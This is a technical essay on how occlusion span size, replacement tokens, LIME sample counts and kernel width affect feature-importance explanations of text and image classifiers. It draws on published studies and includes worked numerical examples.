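| not good | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the first phrase, both words score zero under single-word occlusion, but hiding them together causes a drop of 0.40. In the second, "not" scores −0.70 and "good" scores −0.30, which add up to −1.00, but hiding the whole phrase gives only −0.40. The additive assumption fails in both cases, and only a mask over both words gives the effect of the phrase.

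Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, make the same point with "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion assigns the word a negative score. That score is correct for this sentence, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "interesting" as negative in general.

A sliding mask can only reveal redundancy between words that it covers at the same time. If "superb" is in the first line of a review and "brilliant" is in the last, a five-word mask will miss the redundancy just as a one-word mask does. Full-length film reviews probably contain a lot of redundancy between distant words, since Carton and colleagues found that many marked passages in them support the same prediction.

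Sliding a fixed-length mask over the text and then dividing the results among individual words smooths the scores. Masking words jointly doesn't require this smoothing. One can hide "not good" as a unit and report one score for the phrase, as Jin and colleagues do for phrases taken from a sentence's grammatical structure.

### A control for smoothing

A simple control can separate the two effects. At each position of the longer mask, the sum of the single-word scores for the words under it replaces the measured drop. Averaging these sums over mask positions exactly as the library does, including at the edges, gives the scores the longer mask would have produced if word effects were additive.

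That leaves three explanations to compare with the human rationales: single-word scores, smoothed single-word scores, and scores from the real longer mask. All three must use the same binarisation rule. If agreement rises from 0.20 with single-word scores to 0.35 with smoothing and 0.36 with the real mask, nearly all of the gain comes from smoothing. If it stays at 0.20 with smoothing and reaches 0.36 with the real mask, the gain comes from masking words jointly.

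For "superb, brilliant" with a span of five, the control gives zero everywhere because both single-word scores are zero. The real mask gives 0.32 to each adjective, because four of the five mask positions that cover one also cover the other. It also gives 0.24 to the word on either side. So even when the mask correctly detects joint evidence, it also gives scores to words that the classifier ignores.

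The control needs only one extra query per word, but distinguishing the last two explanations takes some care. Many classifiers add up evidence internally and then convert the total into a probability. Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" each add 2 to an internal score that is otherwise zero, and a logistic function converts the score into a probability. The probability is 0.98 with both words, 0.88 with one and 0.50 with neither. Hiding either word lowers it by 0.10 and hiding both lowers it by 0.48, although the internal evidence is purely additive. Anyone who wants to know how the network combines words should therefore measure the effect of both masks on the internal score. The probability is the right output for someone who only cares what would change the prediction.

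Hiding five consecutive words may also make the input less like the classifier's training data than hiding one word does, which could explain part of the difference. This effect depends on what replaces the hidden words.

### Patch size in image classifiers

Most of the systematic evidence on span size comes from images, where a square patch is occluded instead of a span. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the settings of seven attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels. All four classifiers had classified every photograph correctly, so classification errors could not affect the comparison.

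They began with a test whose right answer is obvious. They placed a tennis ball on an otherwise empty 224 by 224 pixel image, once 19 pixels wide and once 84 pixels wide, and ran occlusion with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. On the large ball, the three smallest patches gave blank heatmaps, because enough of the ball stayed visible for the classifier to recognise it. On the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball.

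In text, the large ball is like a review full of redundant praise, and the small ball is like a single influential word. Counting patch positions also explains the growth. Bansal and colleagues record each drop at the centre of the patch, and a patch p pixels wide touches a ball b pixels wide from b + p − 1 positions along a line. For the small ball and the largest patch, that is 71 positions, nearly four times the width of the ball. With a five-word span in text, recording at the centre would give five words the full score for one influential word, whereas Captum's averaging spreads the score over nine words, with a peak at the influential one. So "occlusion with a span of five" is ambiguous even when the stride is fixed.

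No patch size suits both balls, and a user doesn't usually know how large the evidence is. The PyTorch tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a patch of 45 pixels and a stride of 9, and recommends a patch large enough to change the object's appearance. This advice is sensible, but it requires the user to decide in advance which object matters.

Bansal and colleagues compared heatmaps of the photographs made with patches of 5 to 53 pixels, and separately with patches of 52, 53 and 54 pixels. They measured how similar the heatmaps were, with 1 meaning identical. They also measured localisation error, which is how badly a heatmap locates the main object according to human labels, so it resembles a measure of agreement with human rationales. The figures after ± are standard deviations across patch sizes for the same photograph, averaged over photographs.

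| Classifier | Similarity, 52–54 px | Similarity, 5–53 px | Localisation error, 52–54 px | Localisation error, 5–53 px |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.35 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.37 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.21 |

Changing the patch by one pixel barely altered the heatmaps, but for the two ordinary classifiers it shifted the localisation error of a typical photograph by about 0.1. Bansal and colleagues describe this as roughly 10% of the mean, but it is about a quarter of the mean by their own figures, so they presumably meant ten percentage points.

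Some of this may come from the grid. With a stride of 3 on a 224-pixel image, a 53-pixel patch fits into 58 positions per side and a 54-pixel patch into 57. The software then stretches both grids back to full size, which shifts the values slightly. A localisation measure that has to draw a boundary could plausibly magnify this shift, much as binarisation does for text.

The averages in the table are also misleading for anyone tuning a span size. For GoogLeNet, the mean error is 0.35 over the narrow range of patch sizes and 0.34 over the wide one, yet the scores for individual photographs vary more than twice as much over the wide range. Bansal and colleagues stress that dataset averages, which papers usually report, conceal this sensitivity. They also found that LIME's heatmaps changed with the random seed and the sample count, and that its accuracy scores varied far more with the number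 of image regions than with the seed.

Robust training did not consistently help occlusion across the wide range of patches. Robust training protects a classifier against tiny changes to pixels, whereas occluding with a grey square makes a large change to a small area.

### Span size in text

Direct tests on text are rarer. Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, applied occlusion to systems that rank passages for a search query. They hid whole sentences or windows of five words, recorded the change in relevance score, and kept the most important pieces. They then ranked the passages again using only those pieces and correlated the new order with the original one. A high correlation means the selected text was nearly enough to reproduce the original ranking. The measure therefore resembles sufficiency, and it does not use human rationales.

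Sentences did better than word windows for all five systems. On the top ten results, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.45 for ColBERT and from 0.18 to 0.35 for MonoT5, both neural rankers. Pandian and colleagues suggest that sentences retain more informative content and that neural rankers favour well-formed text. The second reason can't fully explain the improvement, because BM25, a classic formula that ignores word order, also rose from 0.30 to 0.40.

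The comparison changes the unit of masking, but it may also change how much text an explanation keeps. An explanation consisted of either one sentence or six windows of five words. Passages in this collection average 3.4 sentences, so one sentence is nearly 30% of a passage, which may not match the length of the six windows. The result is therefore good evidence that the unit of masking matters, but weaker evidence that larger masks find the important words more accurately.

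Jin and colleagues approached the problem from another side and varied the words around the mask. Their method, sampling and occlusion, scores a phrase as follows:

1. Replace up to N words around the phrase with words drawn from a language model.
2. Record the classifier's output, replace the phrase with padding tokens, and record the drop.
3. Repeat with K different sampled contexts and average the drops.

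For "interesting" in "not interesting", many sampled contexts will not contain "not", so the score reflects how the classifier usually treats the word. This removes the confusing negative score, but explaining why the classifier rejected this particular sentence still requires the original context.

Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases, using film-review snippets from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For a BERT classifier, the correlation was 0.41 with ordinary occlusion and 0.66 with sampled contexts. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.56. They also compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear classifier, and the BERT correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.63.

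Agreement with human raters or a linear classifier doesn't measure faithfulness to BERT, which may handle a phrase differently from the raters and isn't a linear classifier. The gains show that sampling contexts brings the scores closer to a word's ordinary meaning, which is roughly what the method is designed to capture.

The method also adds two settings, N and K. Jin and colleagues used N = 10 and K = 20 as a compromise between quality and the number of queries, which came to 40 per phrase. Both correlations rose with K. They also rose with N at first and then levelled off, which fits the idea that words mostly interact with their near neighbours. Padding the surrounding words instead of sampling them worked much worse at the same N, so the choice of replacement can matter even for words that the explanation isn't about.

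### Deletion, neutral tokens and language models

Each way of hiding a word sets up a different comparison:

| Way of hiding a word | What the original is compared with |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | A shorter text, with the remaining words closed up |
| Padding token or zero vector | A text of the same length with a supposedly empty position |
| Mask token | A text with an unspecified word in that position |
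| Language-model replacement | Texts in which the writer chose another likely word |

The choice of replacement can change occlusion scores greatly. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, discuss the sentence "It's a masterpiece." and imagine a classifier that labels ungrammatical text as negative. Scores from deleting words would then measure the classifier's response to ungrammatical text. Deleting almost any word from a positive sentence would lower the output, whether or not the word carried sentiment, and deleting words from a negative sentence would change nothing.

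Their alternative fills the gap with words from a language model. If p(v) is the probability of word v given the rest of the text, the score is

f(x) − Σ p(v) · f(x with v in the gap)

where f is the classifier's output for the label in question. In practice they drew 100 replacements for each token.

They then trained or reused RoBERTa classifiers for three tasks and correlated these scores with those from deletion and from an "unknown word" token:

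| Task | Correlation with deletion | Correlation with unknown-word token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Is a film-review snippet positive? (SST-2) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

These are all single-word or single-token scores for the same classifiers and texts, so span size can't explain the disagreement. The correlations are lowest on the grammar task. That makes sense, since deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, while replacing it with a language model's prediction tends to keep the sentence grammatical.

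In one example from the paper, RoBERTa correctly labelled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, and only the language-model scores gave "forced" much importance. Among the replacements for "forced", "familiar" came up nine times and left the probability of a negative label at about 1, while "warm" came up four times and reduced it to 0.0007. The score for "forced" averages these outcomes, weighted by how often the language model proposes each word, and so conceals how much they differ.

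That weighting can hide the importance of predictable words. In "two thumbs up", a language model will nearly always replace "up" with "up", so the word's score will be close to zero even if the classifier depends on it. Replacement words can also carry sentiment, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model may produce text that is ungrammatical, or grammatical but makes no sense for the task.

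The problem probably changes with span size. A language model filling a one-word gap can use most of the sentence as context. When five consecutive words are missing, the context constrains the model less, so its replacement is less likely to restore the original evidence and more likely to introduce new evidence. Deletion also becomes riskier, because closing a five-word gap can join two unrelated parts of a sentence.

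### Text outside the training data

A common objection to all these methods is that masked text is outside the classifier's training distribution. The output might therefore drop because the text is unusual, not because evidence was removed.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for a single trained classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data. On inputs unlike anything in the training data, the output depends heavily on the network's random starting weights and its designer's choices. An explanation based on such outputs also reflects these factors, which its readers did not ask about.

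They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained on the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask token always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which the classifier never saw in training. Its output for that input is therefore more or less arbitrary, and occlusion subtracts it from the original output in every explanation.

Hase and colleagues tested which replacements disturb classifiers least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SNLI sentence pairs and SST-2 film-review snippets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest with the mask token and with an attention mask, which prevents the network from attending to the removed tokens. With BERT on SST-2, using zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.5 percentage points lower than using the mask token. With RoBERTa on the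 same data, deleting tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than using the attention mask.

Language-model replacement should produce the most natural text, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best option. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar an input is to the classifier, which seems doubtful here. If a language model replaces "superb" with "dull", a good classifier ought to change its answer, and with 80% of the tokens replaced, most of the text comes from the language model. The low accuracy could therefore reflect ordinary inputs with a different meaning. The comparison is more convincing for the neutral replacements, which add no new evidence.

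They address this by training the classifier on incomplete texts as well. For every training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacements almost disappeared, so the choice of replacement matters much less for a classifier trained this way.

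But retraining produces a new classifier, so it helps only if a team is willing to replace the one already in use. Retraining also changed the deletion test scores, with LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ falling from 52 to 36 points. Hase and colleagues take such changes as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had made the original scores easier to raise. The new classifier may also have learned to make predictions from whatever evidence remained after deletion, in which case part of the drop reflects how that classifier works.

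An "empty" replacement can still affect the output. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that a fully masked sequence did not produce a uniform output in a transformer classifier that averages over all token positions, because the masked positions still contributed to the average. Applying the mask again just before averaging fixed this. Classifiers that predict from a single summary token did not need the second mask. In occlusion, the problem grows with the span, so a five-token mask in a 20-token text supplies a quarter of the average. Before running occlusion on a classifier that averages over positions, it is worth testing it once on a fully masked text to see how far the output is from neutral.

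## Sample count and kernel width in LIME

LIME draws its perturbed copies at random, so two runs on the same text with the same settings can give different scores, whereas occlusion with a fixed replacement always gives the same ones. A larger sample count reduces the difference between LIME runs, but it can't correct for a badly chosen kernel width, because that width helps determine which scores the runs converge to.

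### The weighted regression

Suppose a text has d distinct words and LIME draws n perturbed copies. Let z_ij be 1 if copy i keeps word j and 0 if it doesn't. Let y_i be the classifier's output for copy i, and π_i the weight of that copy. LIME finds the constant b and the scores β_1 to β_d that minimise

Σ_i π_i · (y_i − b − Σ_j β_j · z_ij)² + λ · Σ_j β_j²

The first sum is LIME's weighted squared error. The second is a ridge penalty, a form of regularisation that pulls every score towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Let Z be the table of z_ij and y the list of outputs, both with their weighted averages subtracted, and let W be a diagonal matrix of the weights. The solution is then

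β = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ · ZᵀWy

The matrix ZᵀWZ measures how much information the weighted copies carry about each word. The larger its entries are compared with λ, the more the scores depend on the classifier's outputs rather than on the penalty.

As the sample count n grows, LIME's explanation β approaches a fixed limit. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use separate symbols for the explanation from a finite sample and the one LIME would give on average over unlimited samples. They study a simplified LIME for continuous features, with no kernel weights or penalty, that draws samples from a normal distribution around the input. In the limit, a feature's score is the covariance between that feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the normal distribution. Because the variance appears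 in this expression, sampling more widely can change the score even with unlimited samples.

In ordinary LIME, the kernel width, the distance measure, the unit of masking and the replacement for hidden words can all change the limit that the scores approach as the sample count n grows. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, note that the original implementation keeps the total ridge penalty constant, while the sum of squared errors grows with every sample. The penalty's influence therefore fades as n grows, and it affects the limit only if the user raises λ in proportion to n. Capping the explanation at K words also changes the limit, because the omitted words get no score however many samples the user draws.

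Suppose LIME explains the invented review "Slow start, but superb acting. Four stars." by hiding each word with probability one half and weighting all copies equally. As the sample count grows, the coefficients approach 0.20 each for "four" and "stars", 0.10 for "superb", −0.10 for "slow" and zero for the other three words. For this classifier, these limits happen to equal the Shapley values.

### How fast the error falls

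The standard error of a word's score is its typical distance from the limit in a single run. With equal weights and no penalty, it is about

2s / √(n − d)

where s is the typical error of the linear model on one copy. For the invented review s is 0.10, because a linear model can't reproduce the rule that "four" and "stars" count only when both are present. The table gives the standard error for this review and for a 510-word text with the same s.

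| Words in the text | 1,000 samples | 4,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.0063 | 0.0032 |
| 510 | 0.0090 | 0.0034 |

With seven words, n − d is almost the same as n, so the error falls roughly as 1/√n, and quadrupling the number of samples halves it. With 510 words, going from 1,000 to 4,000 samples cuts the error by more than half, because the regression needs about half of the first 1,000 samples to estimate the 510 scores.

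Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for their simplified LIME that scales similarly. The number of samples that guarantees an error below ε grows as 1/ε² and slightly faster than linearly with the number of features. In their experiments, the explanations converged with far fewer samples than the bound requires.

Most users look at the ranking, which depends on the gaps between scores as much as on the standard error. Suppose the limits for two words in a seven-word text differ by 0.01. A run with 1,000 samples puts them in the wrong order about 13% of the time, and a run with 4,000 samples about 1% of the time. The limits for "four" and "stars" are equal, so their order is random at any sample count. A user who asks for the top five words of this review gets the four that matter and a random one of "start", "but" and "acting".

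### Repeated runs on real data

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case from a breast cancer dataset. The classifier was a random forest that combined the votes of 500 decision trees. Each run drew 1,000 samples and selected the top five features with Lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

This is only one case and one classifier, but the pattern is to be expected when a few features clearly matter and several others have nearly equal scores. Zhou and colleagues also blame Lasso, which tends to select irrelevant features early. Their modified method, S-LIME, adds samples until a statistical test indicates that a repeat run would select the same features. It needs a cap on the sample count because it would otherwise run indefinitely when two features have equal effects.

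Stability can also vary between texts explained with the same classifier. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a simple word-count classifier to separate newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, with 92% accuracy on test data. They ran LIME 100 times on each of two posts and recorded the top three words. For one post, every run selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For the other, most of the selected words had no obvious connection to either topic. In a similar test with posts about Christianity and atheism, different runs could select different words. A user who checked stability only on the first post would therefore have learned little about the others. Odd words don't necessarily make an explanation wrong, since Ribeiro and colleagues found a newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting".

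Long texts can require far more samples. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, explained a neural network that classifies cancers from pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. They used LIME to find the 40 most relevant words. With the default 5,000 samples, the explanations changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME several times on hundreds of reports, they concluded that about 50,000 samples were close to the minimum for repeatable results.

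The formula for the standard error helps explain why such a large increase was necessary. Each word position was masked as a separate feature, so the longest reports had about 3,000 features. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 samples raises n − d from 2,000 to 47,000, which cuts the standard error by a factor of nearly five. If the error depended on n alone, the same increase would cut it by a factor of only about three. Asking for 40 words also makes the task harder, because the gap between the 40th and 41st scores is probably tiny. The figure of 50,000 is therefore specific to these reports and this classifier, and a shorter list of words might have stabilised with fewer samples.

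The extra samples increased the computing time from a few seconds to a few minutes per report. Dhaubhadel and colleagues estimated that 1,000 explanations would take about 80 hours with LIME and 50 minutes with gradient × input, so they used gradient × input for the rest of their work.

Fixing the random seed makes a rerun identical, but it also repeats the same sampling error. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025), a paper on explaining models of tabular data with fewer queries, points out that even the sign of a score can change between seeds, so a variable may appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next.

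### More words than samples

By default, the text version of the original LIME package draws 5,000 samples, according to Dhaubhadel and colleagues, while Interpreto draws 100. For a text with 200 distinct words, 100 samples give LIME 100 equations for 201 unknowns (200 scores and the constant), so the classifier's outputs cannot determine the scores.

A BERT-type classifier can usually read about 510 tokens at once. If LIME uses 50 samples for a segment of that length and gives every token its own score, it has 50 equations and 511 unknowns. A perfect fit to the sampled outputs then doesn't show that the scores are right, because infinitely many sets of scores reproduce all 50 outputs exactly, and the set LIME returns depends on the regularisation or the solver.

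Suppose LIME queries the invented review only twice, once in full and once without "acting" and "four", and the outputs are 0.90 and 0.50. Any two scores for these words that add up to 0.40 explain the drop. A weak ridge penalty gives each word about 0.20, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. Lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is 0.40 however the two words share the drop, so it could equally assign the whole drop to "acting". The classifier ignores "acting", but no one could tell that from these two outputs.

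A hypothetical text of 510 distinct words illustrates the effect on agreement. Forty of the words each add 0.01 to the output, and the rest add nothing. An annotator marks exactly those 40 words, and the explanation selects its 40 highest-scoring words. LIME hides each word with probability one half, weights all sampled copies equally and uses a very weak ridge penalty. The approximate figures below come from treating the sampled copies as random directions in a space with one dimension per word.

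| Samples | Marked words found, out of 40 | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random scores) | 3 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 13 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 35 | 0.88 |
| 511 | 40 | 1.00 |

The classifier and the annotator agree perfectly in this example, yet with 50 samples the explanation misses two thirds of the marked words. On average, LIME gives each marked word about a tenth of its true score and spreads the rest over other words. With 511 samples the scores are exact, but only because the word effects are additive. A real classifier has interactions between words, so it would need more samples.

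Fifty samples can be enough when one word dominates. If a single word has an effect of 0.40 and the other 509 have none, that word gets a score of about 0.04 while the others typically score within 0.005 of zero, so it would almost certainly rank first. Lasso can also do well with few samples when only a few words matter, but with 50 samples it can give non-zero scores to at most 50 words, and it cannot recover 40 weak ones. Low sample counts are therefore most harmful when the evidence is spread across many words, as it seems to be in full-length film reviews.

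### Why sampling noise usually lowers agreement

Sampling noise is unrelated to which words an annotator marked, so as it grows, the ranking of words becomes more random and agreement moves towards the score for random selection. IoU F1 is especially sensitive because noise breaks up runs of neighbouring words.

Averaging over many texts does not remove the loss of agreement caused by sampling noise. Noise raises one word's score as often as it lowers another's, but swapping a marked word for an unmarked one always reduces the overlap. If LIME could reach an average token F1 of 0.50 with unlimited samples and noise reduces it to 0.35, testing on 10,000 reviews instead of 100 only makes the estimate of 0.35 more precise.

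The direction reverses if the limit agrees with human rationales less than chance does. This may be the case for CoS-E, where LIME scored below random rankings. If that result reflects what the classifier relies on, a noisier LIME would score higher on agreement. The same could happen with a classifier that relies on star ratings printed in the text while annotators mark arguments.

Hanxiao Tan's *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) provides indirect evidence that small samples produce nearly random explanations. Tan divided images of handwritten digits into 50 regions, explained a classifier's outputs with LIME, and trained a second network to predict the explanation from the image. Tan then measured what share of the pixels in the network's top quarter were also in LIME's top quarter, which would be 25% by chance. The overlap was 26% with 10 samples per explanation, 45% with 30,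 and 51% with 50. Tan reports 64% for 100 samples, but the paper's combined scores are consistent only if that figure is for 500 samples.

The result for 10 samples is hard to explain unless most of the variation between explanations was noise. If the image had largely determined the explanation, the second network should have learned something from it. However, a predictable explanation isn't necessarily correct, and the experiment did not use human rationales.

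### Kernel width and the limit

The kernel width σ affects the answer even with unlimited samples. Suppose again that LIME hides each word of the invented review with probability one half, and that a copy with h missing words has the weight

π = exp(−h / σ²)

This follows from the usual kernel if D is the Euclidean distance between the strings of ones and zeros, since D² then equals h. In the limit, weighting copies in this way is equivalent to keeping each word with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and giving all copies the same weight. The word "four" raises the output by 0.40, but only if "stars" is present, so its limit is

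0.40 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

The table also gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted copies that would give as precise an estimate as the 1,000 weighted ones. It is usually estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

| Kernel width | Limit for "four" | Effective sample size out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.20 | 997 |
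| 1 | 0.29 | 258 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 8 |

A wide kernel averages the effect of removing "four" over reviews with about half of their words missing, which gives the word's Shapley value. A narrow kernel measures the effect of removing "four" from the nearly complete review, which gives the score from single-word occlusion. Both scores are correct, but narrowing the kernel also discards most of the samples. With a width of 0.25, the eight samples that count are all identical to the full review.

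Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with artificial data, where they knew which features mattered. The data had eight features and were divided into six regions, mainly by three of the features. Within each region, a different rule based on three features determined a point's label. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME on it 100 times at one point in each region. With LIME's default sampling, the explanations mostly picked out the features that separated the regions, and more samples drawn the same way would only have made those explanations more precise. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth for one point, LIME recovered the three features that mattered locally.

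Kernel widths from different papers are difficult to compare because the effect of a given width depends on the distance measure. With 20 features and σ = 0.25, a copy that lacks one feature has a weight of 0.99 under cosine distance and about 0.0000001 under Euclidean distance. The kernel formula can also vary. For tabular data, Stadler and colleagues give it as exp(−D² / 2κ²), so a width of κ in their notation corresponds to 1.41κ here. They give the default width for tabular data as 0.75 times the square root of the number of variables, and say there is still no agreed way to choose it.

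Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, tested five kernel widths on text, with 5,000 samples per explanation. They used film reviews from IMDB, social media posts from HateXplain and news articles from AG News, with a different neural network for each dataset. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of texts for which the classifier made the same prediction from the ten selected words alone as from the full text.

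| Kernel width | IMDB | HateXplain | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| 20 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| 25 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| 30 | 69.0 | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| 35 | 70.0 | 80.6 | 85.5 |

These widths are much larger than 0.25, presumably because the software multiplies cosine distance by 100. Without this scaling, every copy would have a weight above 0.99 and the width would hardly matter. With it, a copy that lacks half its words has a weight of 0.02 at a width of 15 and 0.50 at a width of 35.

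Faithfulness varied by 12 percentage points on IMDB and by less than 3 on the other two datasets. Text length is one likely reason. Ten words make up almost half of an average HateXplain post, so most selections will include the important ones, but ten words chosen from a film review can miss them much more easily.

The peak at a width of 20 on IMDB is not very convincing. Scores rise sharply from 15 to 20 and then mostly decline, with no obvious reason for such a narrow optimum. All five IMDB figures are also whole numbers, which suggests a small test set of perhaps 100 reviews. With a test set that size, each figure would have a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and the gap between the best and worst widths would be only about twice its standard error. Vo and colleagues report variation of at most 0.35 points across five model initialisations, but that doesn't include variation from the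 choice of test reviews.

On IMDB, stop words (such as "the" and "of") and punctuation made up between 36% and 38% of the words LIME selected at every width, so changing the width evidently did little to remove filler from the explanations. The experiment doesn't measure agreement with human rationales.

### Why narrow kernels converge slowly

Tan and colleagues trace much of LIME's instability to the combination of a narrow kernel and a ridge penalty. They analyze images, which LIME divides into regions. It creates each sample by hiding some of these regions at random. With 20 regions, most samples have about ten hidden. At σ = 0.25 with Euclidean distance, such a sample has a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. A sample with just one hidden region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, but only about one sample in 50,000 has at most one region hidden.

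The weighted errors therefore add up to almost zero, while the ridge penalty keeps its full strength, so the regression minimizes its total loss by setting every score close to zero. The ranking of these small scores depends on the few nearby samples that happened to be drawn, so it changes with the random seed.

For the seven-word review, with σ = 0.25, λ = 1 and an unpenalized constant term, 1,000 samples give "four" a score of about 0.0000004, although its limit is 0.40. Reaching half of that limit would take more than a billion samples, even though the review has only 128 distinct versions. Removing the penalty would solve the problem in this case, because the outputs contain no random error and a few copies that each lack one word are enough to determine the scores.

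In their main experiment, Tan and colleagues explained the outputs of an image classifier for 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten seeds for each. They measured stability by comparing the top 20 regions from two runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. At σ = 0.25, LIME scored only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, which means two runs shared 11 or 12 of their 20 regions. If an image had 40 regions, two random lists would share about 10 and score roughly 0.33, so LIME may have been barely more consistent than chance. The linear model also explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's outputs.

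Giving all samples equal weight made LIME much more stable at narrow widths. But this amounts to choosing a very wide kernel, which would lower the score for "four" from 0.40 to 0.20 in the invented review. Removing the penalty helped only a little. At σ = 5, neither change made much difference.

Tan and colleagues' own method, GLIME, moves the weighting into the sampling step. The version that converges to the same explanation as LIME keeps each region with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weights all samples equally, so it doesn't query the model on samples that LIME would give almost no weight. They prove upper bounds on the number of samples needed for a given error, which contain a factor of 2⁸ᵈ for LIME but only d⁵ for GLIME. Because these are upper bounds, the practical advantage could be much smaller.

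In the experiments, GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples, but some of that stability may arise because almost no regions are hidden. At σ = 0.25, the formula hides each region with a probability of about one in nine million, so the chance of hiding even one region in 1,024 samples of a 40-region image is below 1%. If the code follows the published formula, nearly every run uses the same unaltered photograph for all 1,024 samples and gives no information about any region. All regions would then tie, and the software would probably break the ties the same way each time, which could explain the reported Jaccard index of 0.998. At σ = 0.5, where GLIME regularly hides regions, the index is 0.77 with the same number of samples, still well above LIME's result for the narrower kernel.

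Tan and colleagues also ran a smaller test on text, in which they explained the outputs of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, for 100 IMDB reviews. GLIME was again more stable than LIME, and LIME became more stable as the kernel widened.

The problem occurs only when the kernel gives samples negligible weights, and σ = 0.25 does this only with some distance measures. Under cosine distance, a copy missing half its words has a weight of about 0.25 at this width, so most samples still affect the fit. A user can check this before querying the classifier by computing the effective sample size from the weights.

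Sampling close to the input differs from down-weighting distant samples because every sample still counts in full. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, a narrower sampling distribution therefore made explanations converge faster. However, according to their theory, explanations can change more abruptly between similar inputs as the distribution narrows, even with unlimited samples.

### Query budgets for large language models

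Running 5,000 queries takes a few seconds with a small classifier, but a large language model has to process a long prompt for each query, so the sample count can determine whether LIME is practical. Stadler and colleagues make the same point about any model that takes a lot of compute to run, since explaining every prediction with 5,000 samples multiplies the number of model evaluations by about 5,000. They use fewer samples by choosing informative ones instead of drawing them at random, but they test this on tabular data, where a sample is a row of numbers rather than a prompt with parts removed.

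A common way to apply LIME to generated text is to hold the model's answer fixed and measure its probability after removing parts of the prompt. Each sample then requires one pass over the prompt and the answer. Generating a new answer for each sample takes more compute and requires a measure of similarity between answers, which adds another setting.

The number of queries also depends on the unit of masking. Consider an invented prompt of 3,000 words in 150 sentences:

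| | Masking words | Masking sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores to estimate | 3,000 | 150 |
| Queries for occlusion, one unit at a time | 3,001 | 151 |
| Fewest samples for a unique LIME fit | 3,001 | 151 |
| Samples for LIME at ten per unit | 30,000 | 1,500 |

At one second per query, the larger query count in the last row takes more than eight hours and the smaller takes 25 minutes. Ten samples per unit is only an illustration. The pathology reports needed about 17 samples per token at their maximum length, and a model with strong interactions between sentences could need more than that.

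Masking whole sentences instead of words changes the scores LIME converges to as the sample count grows, as well as the amount of computation. A sentence's score isn't the sum of its word scores, because hiding words together has a different effect from hiding each one separately, as with "not good". Sentence masking can account for redundancy within a sentence, but it can't show which words mattered.

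With sentence masking, agreement depends on how much of each sentence the annotators marked. If they marked three words in a 20-word sentence, selecting the whole sentence gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.15 and a token F1 of only 0.26, even though the sentence is the right one. Sentence masking fits the annotations in MultiRC much better because the human rationales there consist of whole sentences.

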